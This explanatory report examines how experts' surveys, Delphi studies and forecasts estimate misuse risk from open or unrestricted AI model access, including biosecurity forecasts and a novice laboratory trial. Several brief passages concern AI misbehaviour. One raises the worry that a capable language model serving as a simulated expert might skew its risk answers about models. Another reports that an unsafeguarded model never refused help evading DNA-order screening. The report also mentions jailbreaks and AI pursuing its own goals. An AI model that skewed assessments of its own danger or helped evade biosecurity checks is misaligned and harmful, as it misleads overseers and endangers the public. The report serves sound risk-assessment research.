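Experts may disagree about the risk from AI only because they disagree about how quickly AI will improve. A conditional forecast removes that source of disagreement by asking them for a probability on the assumption that something has happened. In an example from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, experts assume that a certain task is the hardest a model can solve, then estimate how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to the model could develop a given type of malware. They do this for about five tasks of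 increasing difficulty. Their answers form a rough curve relating capability to risk, and an analyst can place a new model on it without reconvening the panel.

Researchers who ask experts how access affects risk need two conditional forecasts, for example the chance of a disaster by 2030 if developers keep publishing the weights of their best models, and the chance if they stop. The difference between the two may not measure the risk that access adds, because the reason the releases stop can also affect the forecast. Governments might stop them because an attack had already happened, so a careful forecaster could think a disaster more likely if releases stop, while still believing that restrictions work. Researchers therefore have to specify why the releases stop, or ask experts to hold everything else fixed.

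Vague conditions also make forecasts harder to interpret. Saeri and colleagues asked for probabilities in a world where governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. When experts give forecasts under two alternative conditions, at most one forecast can be scored, because at most one of the conditions will come true.

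### Breaking a risk into steps

When a question about a whole disaster needs too many kinds of knowledge for one expert, organisers can ask separately about the attempts, each step of the attack and the damage, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* does. A virologist can then estimate a beginner's chance of growing a virus without needing a view on terrorists' motives. Separate estimates also show which premises experts dispute, which is one reason GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* recommends numerical estimates.

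The methodology's developers tested whether experts pay attention to such numbers. They sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, after secretly falsifying three of them and the accompanying reasons. The expert objected to all three. This result is mildly reassuring, though the test involved only one person.

Splitting an attack into more steps doesn't always improve the estimate. Experts may picture different routes through the same step, and the combined estimate may then describe an attack that nobody would carry out. Small errors also multiply, so if a panel overestimates each of five steps by a factor of 1.5, its estimate for the whole attack is too high by a factor of about 7.6 (1.5⁵). And the steps are seldom independent. Jackson and colleagues note that a model good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection, but that most risk models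 leave out such links. Including them is laborious, because ten quantities form 45 pairs to assess.

The workload is heavy even without those links. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* needed estimates of ten factors at five levels of AI capability, so every expert had to give 50 best guesses, each with a range and reasons. Estimating the factors for one such model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

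### Language models as panellists

Lorenz and Fritz propose to avoid this cost by using language models as the experts. They give the same evidence to five copies of a model, each instructed to play a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. The copies produce estimates and reasons, another copy summarises these anonymously, and the five then revise their estimates. The process is cheap enough to repeat whenever the evidence changes.

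Nobody knows the true value of these risks, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the method on something they could check. They took the published success rates of AI agents on three sets of hacking tasks, hid one result at a time, and had the panel estimate it from the others. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 as the panellists, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The panel's estimates became far worse when the researchers concealed the names of the agents and tasks, as expected if the estimates depend on relevant evidence.

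They then used simulated panels to repeat three studies that had used human experts. In one, on the chance of successful malware development, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of the two human panels by an average of 5 points, while the human panels differed from each other by 16.6. The match was worse for sea-level rise, where the simulated panels' median for 2050 under strong warming was about half the human median. It was also worse for the number of attackers and attempts, which matters here because unrestricted access to raw models could change those numbers too.

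In a study of ransomware, the simulated panels estimated much lower ransom payments than the human experts did. The written reasons showed that most of the simulated panellists had multiplied the typical payment by the share of victims who pay, although the question was only about victims who paid. Clearer wording of the question removed most of the gap.

The simulated experts were too similar, though. In the ransomware study, specialists played by a single model differed by an average of only 2.4 points in the first round and 0.5 after seeing the summary. When two different models played the same specialist, their answers differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. A panel of five personas played by one model is therefore closer to one expert asked five times than to five experts. In the hacking tests, the ranges the panellists considered plausible contained the true value in only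 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks.

Jackson and colleagues make a more basic objection that the method is circular, since it uses language models to assess the danger of language models, and a sufficiently capable one might skew its answers. They also expect policymakers to trust simulated panels less than human ones, even when both are equally accurate. Simulated panels look most useful for filling in a first draft of a risk model and finding ambiguous questions before human experts see them. They can't count toward an expert consensus, because their answers derive largely from what people have already written.

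### What ten experts can agree on

Suppose ten experts estimate how many percentage points unrestricted access to raw models adds to the yearly chance of a disaster, and they answer 0.01, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1, 2, 5 and 10. The highest estimate is 1,000 times the lowest, and there are several reasonable ways to combine them all.

| Way of combining the estimates | All ten experts | Without the expert who said 10 |
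|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Geometric mean | about 0.28 | about 0.19 |
| Mean | about 1.9 | about 0.96 |

The median is the midpoint of the answers, and it would be the same if the highest estimate had been 50%. The geometric mean (here the tenth root of the ten numbers multiplied together) suits estimates that differ by orders of magnitude, but it falls to zero if any expert answers zero. The ordinary mean depends heavily on the highest answers. In this panel it is higher than seven of the ten estimates, and removing one person halves it. Still, it is the natural choice for someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, because a one-in-ten chance that the true figure is 10% adds one percentage point to the mean.

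These differences could change policy. A government that acts on any added risk above 1 percentage point a year would act if it used the mean but not if it used the median. If the disaster would kill 10,000 people, the median implies 25 extra expected deaths a year and the mean about 187.

Ten experts could all agree that access raises risk but disagree about how much, and a newspaper could still truthfully report a unanimous panel. Experts can also reach an intermediate kind of agreement, on how to rank countermeasures. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can give very different totals but put the same countermeasures in the same order, which may be enough for someone deciding where to spend money.

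Experts' risk estimates don't determine whether they agree on policy. The expert who said 0.01 might favour restrictions because the disaster would be terrible and the restrictions seem cheap. The one who said 10 might oppose them because they believe copies would circulate anyway and the money would be better spent on vaccines. Better evidence could settle questions such as whether restrictions work, but not how much freedom to give up for a given reduction in risk. Saeri and colleagues found a similar divide in their study, describing the disagreement over who is exposed to AI risks as largely factual and the disagreement over who should be responsible as largely about values.

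### How a panel can look more united than it is

One way to get a consensus is to invite people who already think alike. Organisers often start with their own contacts and ask them to suggest others, a practice called snowballing. Researchers who worry about AI tend to know others who worry about it, and the same goes for sceptics. Schifano and Niederberger pass on the advice to choose experts deliberately for their variety. They also note that mixed panels reach consensus on fewer points than uniform ones. Agreement in a mixed panel is therefore stronger evidence.

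People who decline to take part can distort the result just as much. Saeri and colleagues recruited through their own database, referrals, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

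A response rate of 20% can be harmless or badly misleading, depending on who doesn't reply. Imagine 1,000 experts who are evenly split on whether access is dangerous. If 30% of the worried half reply and only 10% of the others do, the survey collects 150 worried answers and 50 unworried ones. That is 75% agreement, which many studies would count as consensus. Jiang and colleagues advise recording why people decline, to see whether their reasons might be related to their opinions. They also describe a trial whose organisers selected experts at random, which prevents organisers from favouring people they know but still allows those selected to decline.

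The wording of questions can create agreement too. People with quite different views can accept an item such as "powerful AI should not be available to everyone without safeguards", because it combines a claim about risk with a policy and leaves the models and safeguards unspecified. Saeri and colleagues used some broad categories because finer ones would have made a long survey unmanageable. That is a fair reason, but one category, weapons and cyberattacks, covered everything from national programmes for autonomous weapons to individuals misusing ordinary AI tools, so an answer about the whole category can't be read as an answer about raw models. In one experiment that Schifano and Niederberger cite, people also gave more moderate answers to longer and more abstract statements, and a cluster of moderate answers is easy to mistake for a shared view.

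Experts may also move towards the majority view simply because most of the group holds it. Schifano and Niederberger describe a study in which participants were more likely to shift towards the group's opinion when they learned that agreement exceeded 75%. Anonymity helps because people can disagree without losing face. Written reasons also help because they give people more than a percentage to respond to. But the organiser has to condense those reasons, and *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) warns that this can introduce bias when the panel is large.

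Convergence can equally be a sign of learning. In all six workshops that Burgman and colleagues ran, average accuracy improved after discussion, as people cleared up what the questions meant and heard facts they hadn't known. Nobody can tell from the final answers alone how much of the convergence came from learning and how much from pressure. Organisers can help by also publishing the first-round answers and the reasons people gave for changing their minds. If ten estimates begin a factor of 1,000 apart and end a factor of three apart, readers need to know what new argument or fact brought them together.

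## What AI specialists say in surveys

No survey appears to have asked AI specialists directly whether unrestricted access to base models or to models without safeguards raises the risk of misuse. Surveys have asked related questions, including whether researchers should share trained models, whether companies should open-source powerful ones, and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The answers mostly favour caution, but none isolates the effect of access.

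### Should researchers share trained models?

The survey question closest to the issue of raw models is also the oldest, though it was not written to address them. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) asked it in a survey from September and October 2019, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the questionnaire.

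One question was about "publicly sharing" seven parts of a research project. Each researcher rated three of them, chosen at random, from 0 ("it doesn't matter") to 5 ("it must be shared every time").

| Part of the research | Mean, from 0 to 5 | People who rated it |
|---|---|---|
| General description of the methods | 4.81 | 172 |
| Results | 4.63 | 174 |
| Detailed description of the methods | 4.52 | 161 |
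| Algorithms | 4.30 | 153 |
| Code | 3.74 | 143 |
| Training data | 3.54 | 173 |
| Trained model | 3.46 | 143 |

In the survey, 22% said that researchers must share the trained model every time, while 84% said this about the general description of the methods. The 22% is about 31 of the 143 researchers who rated sharing the trained model, and its margin of error is roughly seven percentage points.

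The mean of 3.46 lies between "researchers are encouraged to share" and "researchers need a very strong reason not to share", so the typical respondent still leaned towards openness, and the other 78% cannot be assumed to have wanted models kept private. The scale also had no option for "researchers should not share this". The lowest answers available to someone who feared misuse were to leave the choice to the researchers or to call sharing unimportant, and neither answer would show that fear. Others may have hesitated for reasons unrelated to misuse, such as an employer's trade secrets.

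In 2019 hardly anyone trained models to refuse requests, so sharing a trained model nearly always meant sharing a raw one. But most of those models could do little harm. OpenAI's text generator GPT-2 was the controversial case that year. OpenAI first published a smaller version, citing possible "malicious purposes", and released the full model eight months later. GPT-2 is much weaker than current models, and a researcher who would have shared it may not want to share the weights of a 2026 model.

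Zhang and colleagues asked a question closer to misuse, about whether research institutions should conduct pre-publication review of work with some chance of adverse impacts. In this review, the lead and senior authors would discuss the ethics of publishing for at least an hour and could decide to withhold part of the work. Even after considering the time this would take researchers, 59% agreed that institutions should do it, while about a third disagreed.

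Support for review was higher among researchers who knew more about AI safety research and among those who wanted more of it. Neither trait significantly predicted how openly researchers thought research should be shared, averaged over the three parts they rated. It seems that many researchers wanted their colleagues to consider harm before publishing but still expected them to publish in most cases.

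The specialists rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 issues over the next ten years. Preventing AI cyberattacks scored 2.40 out of 3, between "somewhat" and "very" important, and ranked ninth. Bias in criminal justice came first and the safety of self-driving cars second. In a 2018 survey that asked the American public a similar question, cyberattacks came second.

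Restricting access also means that someone has to decide who gets it, and the researchers had limited trust in the organisations most likely to control it. Zhang and colleagues asked how much respondents trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). OpenAI scored 1.50, Microsoft 1.43, Google 1.35, the US government 0.94 and Facebook 0.58. Scientific associations scored 2.12, and the idea of an intergovernmental research body like the physics laboratory CERN scored 2.08. A researcher with these views could think open access is risky and still oppose letting a company decide who gets it.

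### Should companies open-source powerful models?

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports a survey that GovAI ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023, a few weeks after the release of GPT-4. GovAI invited 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 (55%) responded. The survey consisted of 50 statements about what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. For each statement, respondents could choose one of five answers, which GovAI scored from -2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"), or say that they didn't know.

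Several of the statements concern who may use a model and on what terms. Respondents had to answer most of them, but the one on customer checks was optional.

| Practice, in shortened form | People who answered | Agreed | Disagreed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety restrictions on powerful models after deployment | 51 | 98.0% | 0% | 1.80 |
| Close monitoring of deployed systems and their uses | 51 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 1.75 |
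| Checks on customers' identity before they use powerful models | 38 | 86.8% | 0% | 1.35 |
| Release in stages, starting with few users | 51 | 92.2% | 3.9% | 1.33 |
| No open-sourcing of powerful models unless shown to be safe | 51 | 84.3% | 13.7% | 1.25 |
| Serious consideration of releasing powerful models only through an API | 51 | 76.5% | 7.8% | 1.19 |

(An API, or application programming interface, is a way for a customer's software to use a model that stays on the company's computers.)

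In GovAI's survey, 98% of respondents agreed with a statement calling for "appropriate" safety restrictions on models. The statement's examples included limits on who can use a model and how, so it covers access as well as refusals. But few people would object to "appropriate" restrictions, and respondents could agree whether they wanted only a ban on spam or a licence for every user.

Of the people surveyed, 29 strongly agreed with the statement on open-sourcing, 14 somewhat agreed, one was neutral, six somewhat disagreed and one strongly disagreed. Nobody chose "I don't know". Only two of the 50 statements had a higher rate of disagreement.

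The full statement opposed open-sourcing powerful models but made an exception for any company that can show that releasing one this way is "sufficiently safe". The exception makes the statement easy to agree with. A respondent who thinks that every model then in existence was harmless could strongly agree, expecting companies to demonstrate safety easily. So could a respondent who thinks that no powerful model will ever be safe to publish. The two would make opposite decisions about almost any real release.

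A respondent who disagrees must reject the burden of proof itself, perhaps because they believe that nobody can demonstrate the safety of a general-purpose tool, or that critics of a release should show the danger first. Seven people rejected even this mild condition, and their answers are better evidence of their position than the other 43 are of the majority's.

GovAI originally labelled the statement "No open-sourcing", but changed this to "no unsafe open-sourcing" in the published paper to avoid misconceptions. Given the exception, a respondent who strongly agreed in 2023 could have welcomed OpenAI's release of gpt-oss two years later, since OpenAI had tried to demonstrate beforehand that the added risk was small.

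The statement about APIs has no such exception, since a company that released its powerful models only through an API would not publish their weights at all. Fewer people strongly agreed with this statement (45%, against 57% for the one on open-sourcing), and four didn't know. GovAI had softened the wording to ask companies only to "strongly consider" the practice, and suspects that agreement would otherwise have been even lower.

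Respondents could also suggest practices that GovAI had missed. One person suggested that companies limit API access to vetted applications to prevent misuse, while another suggested that they use responsible-AI licences and other arrangements between fully closed and fully open. These are only two responses, but they show a disagreement over access that the rating scale couldn't record.

### Agreement without a price

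GovAI suspects that its abstract wording contributed to the high levels of agreement, and calls this "a feature, not a bug". The wording is defensible because GovAI wanted to find practices with broad support, which others could then work out in detail. The survey is less helpful for learning how dangerous the experts thought open release was, because GovAI didn't ask for their reasons. Somebody might oppose open-sourcing for fear of bioweapons or of an AI system escaping human control, or because published weights make it hard to fix a faulty product.

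The statements also don't specify a time period. GovAI acknowledges that some respondents may have been thinking of the present and others of a period closer to AGI. Someone who thought GPT-4 was harmless but expected its successors to be dangerous could agree that companies should not open-source "powerful" models, and mean only the successors.

The statements also leave out the burden of each practice. Both surveys covered pre-publication review, and their results show how much this omission might matter. Zhang and colleagues specified an hour-long discussion and told respondents to take the burden into account, and 59% agreed. GovAI's statement was that companies should conduct an internal review to assess potential harms before publishing research. It didn't mention any burden, and 98% agreed.

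Wording can explain at most part of the gap of 39 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in general, while GovAI chose people who worked on the safety and governance of advanced AI. The surveys were also about three and a half years apart, and GovAI asked about a handful of ambitious companies, not every university. Still, support for roughly the same idea was 59% in one survey and 98% in the other, so it's risky to treat either figure as the level of support among "AI experts". The statement on open-sourcing also leaves out any drawbacks, such as the loss to researchers who need the weights for their work.

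Respondents spent little time weighing each statement. They took a median of 11 minutes to complete the survey, or 13 to 22 seconds per statement, depending on how many of the optional ones they answered.

### Who the 51 were

GovAI's survey received responses from 51 of the 92 people invited, and response rates above half are uncommon in surveys of busy specialists. Support for the statement on open-sourcing among all 92 would have been 47% if the other 41 had all rejected it and 91% if they had all accepted it. Support for safety restrictions would have been at least 54%, so a majority of those invited supported them even if none of the 41 did.

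These limits apply only to the people GovAI invited. GovAI says its choice of leading experts was subjective, probably biased towards people its researchers knew, and strongly weighted towards specialists in AGI safety and governance. The sample therefore probably overstates concern among AI researchers as a whole. GovAI recommends that later surveys add people from fields such as safety engineering and from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

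Thirty-three of the 51 respondents allowed GovAI to publish their names. Eleven of these gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation, and none gave Meta, the large American company best known for publishing model weights. One worked at the model-sharing website Hugging Face. None listed an institution in Asia. The 18 anonymous respondents may have been more varied.

About half the respondents worked at AI companies. Many of GovAI's 50 statements described practices these companies already followed or had said they would follow, so their employees' approval is not very surprising. A company that sells access to a closed model also has a commercial reason to dislike competitors that give models away. Its employees may still be right about the risk, and they know the models better than most people do. But their agreement would be more persuasive if it went against their employers' interests.

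### Company staff, academics and regions

On open-sourcing, in fact, company staff were no keener on restriction than anyone else. GovAI published the mean scores for each sector.

| Practice, in shortened form | AI companies | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety restrictions after deployment | 1.92 | 1.82 | 1.64 |
| Customer checks | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.33 |
| Release in stages | 1.32 | 1.45 | 1.27 |
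| No open-sourcing unless shown to be safe | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.27 |
| Serious consideration of API-only release | 1.08 | 1.44 | 1.50 |

The sectors differed most over releasing models only through an API, which company staff were the least enthusiastic about. The survey included 25 people from companies and 11 to 13 from each of the other sectors, so chance could easily produce differences of this size. GovAI found no significant difference between sectors on any single statement.

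GovAI reported that company staff agreed more strongly overall, with a mean of 1.54 against 1.16 for academics and 1.36 for civil society. It called the differences significant and suggested that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more. One reason to doubt this is the way GovAI ran its statistical test. The Mann-Whitney test produces a number that can't exceed the size of one group multiplied by the size of the other, so the maximum for 25 company employees and 13 academics is 325. GovAI reports 325,295, so it must have entered every rating separately, as if one person's 50 answers came from 50 different people. That makes chance differences look far more significant than they are.

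The other reason is that company staff and academics score almost the same in GovAI's own table of results by sector. Averaging the scores over all 50 statements gives about 1.42 for company staff and 1.45 for academics. The headline figures may treat skipped questions differently. Either way, the survey isn't good evidence that the people who build the models are more or less cautious than academics.

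Zhang and colleagues had a larger sample and also found little difference between academics and people in industry. Academics gave the sharing of trained models a mean score of 3.54 and people in industry gave it 3.05, but the two groups' views on sharing did not differ significantly overall.

Where people had studied seems to have mattered more. Researchers with a first degree from Asia rated the sharing of trained models 4.04, compared with 3.29 for those with a European degree and 3.16 for those with a North American one. The gap between Asia and North America is nearly four times its standard error, the amount by which such a gap would typically vary by chance. But these two groups were small (45 and 34 people), and comparing several regions on seven parts of research would be expected to produce some large gaps by chance. The finding is still worth following up because developers in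 China now publish many of the strongest open-weight models. A panel drawn from British and American institutions may miss a real difference of opinion about openness.

### What would count as safe enough?

GovAI's exception leaves open how safe "sufficiently safe" is and who should judge. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements about thresholds to 166 experts between August and October 2024, and held a public consultation alongside. A threshold here is a point at which a developer has to assess a model further or add protections. It can be a dangerous ability, a level of risk, or an amount of training compute (the calculation used to train a model).

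Participants generally agreed that several kinds of organisation should set the thresholds together, and that there should be different types of threshold for different purposes. If they are right, a company should not be the only judge of whether its own model is safe to publish, a point that GovAI's statement leaves open.

The experts were divided on how to set the thresholds, how many there should be, and what role training compute should play. The role of compute matters for open weights because compute is the easiest measure to apply. A regulator can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. A model's abilities are closer to what people worry about, but they take longer to measure, and other people can improve them after the model is published. The 84% who accepted GovAI's statement on open-sourcing had agreed that companies should pass a test, but a year later a larger group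 of experts could not agree on how to design one.

Schuett and colleagues studied when precautions should begin, not how much risk any form of access adds. An expert could favour strict thresholds and still believe that no existing open-weight model is close to reaching them.

### A 10% chance of catastrophe

In a Delphi study published in June 2026, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to estimate how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause harm of various sizes between late 2025 and late 2030. The worst level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

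They did this for two futures. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they are already doing but add no further measures aimed at AI. In the other, they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

One of the 24 risks was weapons and cyberattacks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, defines it as the use of AI to develop cyber weapons, to develop or improve other weapons (including chemical, biological and nuclear ones), or to otherwise cause mass harm. Under business as usual, it was among the five most severe risks, and the experts put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe above 10%. It was one of only five risks for which that chance stayed above 10% with pragmatic measures in place.

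The study covered two other kinds of malicious use: large-scale disinformation and surveillance, and fraud and manipulation, including sexual imagery of real people. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from each at between 5% and 10% with pragmatic measures in place. They therefore regarded weapons and cyberattacks as the hardest kind of misuse to control. One expert wrote that even with safety measures, "the potential for catastrophic misuse remains".

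They gave a higher figure, 21.5% under business as usual, to AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception, hacking or designing weapons. This category includes misuse, but also accidents and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both categories, so adding the two figures would count some disasters twice.

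A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year. MIT notes that this level of risk would be intolerable under most established risk-management frameworks. But the estimates look less reliable when combined, because together they could imply a chance of catastrophe that few of the experts can have believed. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. If those 18 were independent and each stood at exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

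Part of the explanation is that a single disaster could count under several headings. Another part is that the word "catastrophic" is broad. A computer worm that costs the world economy $100 billion reaches the same level as a pandemic that kills a million people, and an expert may have had either in mind. The published figures are also means, which a few very high answers can pull up. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of what the experts believed, not as calibrated frequencies, and treat 10% as a convenient reference level. Their range of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities reflects uncertainty about the panel's average, which is much smaller than the uncertainty about the risk itself.

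The estimates cover AI as a whole, and neither future isolates the effect of access to raw models. Business as usual in late 2025 included refusal training and filters on commercial services, but also the regular release of new open-weight models. Some experts may have counted limits on publishing weights among the pragmatic measures, while others may have assumed that publication would continue. The difference between the estimates for the two futures therefore can't show how much risk the experts thought such limits would remove.

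The experts assigned most of the responsibility for AI risks to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable. One expert compared AI to social media, where individuals spread false stories but the platforms are the best place to intervene. This view is consistent with developers restricting access to their models, but a developer could also meet its responsibility by testing a model thoroughly and then publishing the weights.

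The panel was deliberately broad, including professors, government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and people who manage AI risk at banks and other large companies. That mix suits a study of risks ranging from discrimination to environmental damage, but it is less suited to assessing biological weapons, because a simple average gives a virologist's estimate the same weight as a bank risk manager's.

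## What biosecurity experts forecast and how the forecasts fared

Biologists and biosecurity specialists have made forecasts about language models that are much more specific than AI specialists' survey answers, and some of these forecasts can now be checked. Models matched top virologists on a written test years earlier than the experts expected, but they helped beginners in a laboratory much less than expected.

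### The 2025 forecasting study

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) collected the most detailed forecasts in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts) how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The respondents then estimated the same risk under 13 assumptions about what language models could do. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME magazine.

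The panel suited the question well. Of the 46 experts, 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. The panel included faculty from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of a research consortium for engineering biology, and think tank researchers. Others had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, whose attendees probably worry about the subject more than the average biologist does.

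| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| Models match the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

An increase in yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5% means one such epidemic about every 67 years instead of every 330. The experts were forecasting epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people, so the expected toll rises from at least 300 deaths a year to at least 1,500. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

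In the second and third rows, the median expert gave a higher risk if a model did well on a test than if half of all non-experts could make a live influenza virus. This is surprising, because non-experts having that ability would be a far bigger change in the world. Several of the other abilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, so perhaps the experts took any striking advance as a sign that AI was becoming dangerous in general. The study gave them more reason to do so by asking them to imagine the advances happening by early 2026, when most had not expected these until the 2030s. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% therefore probably includes their reaction to much faster AI progress, as well as the effect of the ability itself.

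Luca Righetti, who co-authored the study, also built a risk model for GovAI that covered only epidemics started by a lone attacker. In that model, AI assistance raised the yearly risk of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Its results somewhat support the panel's numbers, although the two projects are not fully independent.

### Closed weights, jailbreaks and DNA orders

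The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is the experts' estimate for three measures combined, so it doesn't show what restricting access alone would achieve. Governments would require the most advanced models to have closed weights, companies would protect those models against jailbreaks (tricks that get a guarded model to answer), and major economies would require companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders. The summary's list of key findings mentions the last two measures but not closed weights.

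The combined measures removed 0.85 percentage points of risk, but the headline figures don't show how much of that came from limiting access to models. If screening DNA orders alone would have brought the risk down to 0.5%, closed weights and jailbreak protection together removed only another 0.1 points, but if screening alone would have brought it down only to 1.1%, they removed another 0.7. An expert who opposes open weights and one who thinks them harmless could therefore both have answered 0.4%. The scenario also covered only the most advanced models, not the older raw models that people have already downloaded.

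DNA-order screening works at a later stage than any safeguard on a model. Commercial suppliers make DNA to the sequences customers send them. Those that screen orders check whether the sequence looks dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening can stop an attacker regardless of which model they used, including a raw one running on a laptop.

When TIME covered the study in July 2025, suppliers had no legal duty to screen. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes American moves towards making screening general practice, including a 2024 White House framework and purchasing rules tied to National Institutes of Health research funding. Rules tied to funding don't bind buyers without grants, so Harvard's Belfer Center recommends screening every order longer than 50 nucleotides (the letters of the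 genetic code), including private-sector orders, and making suppliers report customers who fail the checks.

The Federation's report summarises a meeting of more than 50 experts from universities, industry and government in June 2025. Participants considered safeguards and access controls on models necessary but insufficient, and several saw DNA screening as especially useful. They wanted several layers of defence, including monitoring for outbreaks and preparing for any that are not prevented. These layers also have weaknesses. For example, BioWatch, an American programme to detect biological attacks in cities, gave so many false alarms, often because of naturally occurring microbes, that people lost trust in it.

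Safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders can also depend on each other. A commercial assistant should refuse to help someone get an order past a supplier's checks, but the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested without safeguards never refused such a request. If raw models are good at helping people evade these checks, unrestricted access to them would make screening less effective, so the protection from the two measures could not be estimated separately and added together.

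### A result that most expected after 2030

The study's troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test. Virologists wrote its questions, which ask what went wrong in an experiment and sometimes include images. Each question lists possible answers, and more than one may be correct. The test is meant to measure the practical knowledge that researchers usually pick up from colleagues, but it is a written test.

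Most of the study's respondents thought models would not match the best team of virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had matched the team by April 2025, a few months after the survey. The two organisations thought models had probably also reached another ability in the study, performing strongly on long-form questions about making biological threats. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, says that o3 did better than 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities.

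TIME reported that, according to experts, today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. This follows if the experts revised their estimates as they had predicted, because the condition for the 1.5% forecast had been met. But people don't always do so, and TIME said that the institute planned to survey the same experts again to find out.

After August 2025, when the o3 result had been public for months, the institute asked 77 people a nearly identical question as part of a study of a laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the first panel's estimate before anyone assumed an advance in AI. The later question also covered outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, so if anything the figure should have been higher. The two panels had different members,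 and some respondents may not have heard about o3. Still, if experts in general had thought that the o3 result meant a fivefold increase in risk, the second panel's estimate should have been at least somewhat higher.

Respondents to the later survey also differed widely around the median. A quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. "Human-caused" included laboratory accidents, so even respondents who gave the same number may have disagreed about how much of the risk came from misuse.

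### Active Site's laboratory trial

The o3 result did not show whether a beginner could use a model's knowledge to do laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates the use of AI in biology, tested this in a randomised trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind.

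The participants were 153 people in the Boston area with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. A statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without language models, and 77 to use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. All of them had four hours of training in using models before learning which group they were in. They then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

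The tasks were harmless but resembled the work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus common in research. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

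The models ran without the developers' safety classifiers, so the participants' access was closer to raw model access than to an ordinary subscription. However, the trial compared people who had these models with people who had none, and didn't include a group with fully guarded models. It therefore measured how much the models helped in total, and removing safeguards presumably helps no more than that.

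Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The models included o3, which had matched the best team of virologists on the written test.

### What the trial could have missed

The trial had only nine successes, too few to measure the effect on the core tasks precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with models ran from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. Given how few succeeded, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore good evidence against the enormous effect that some people feared, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

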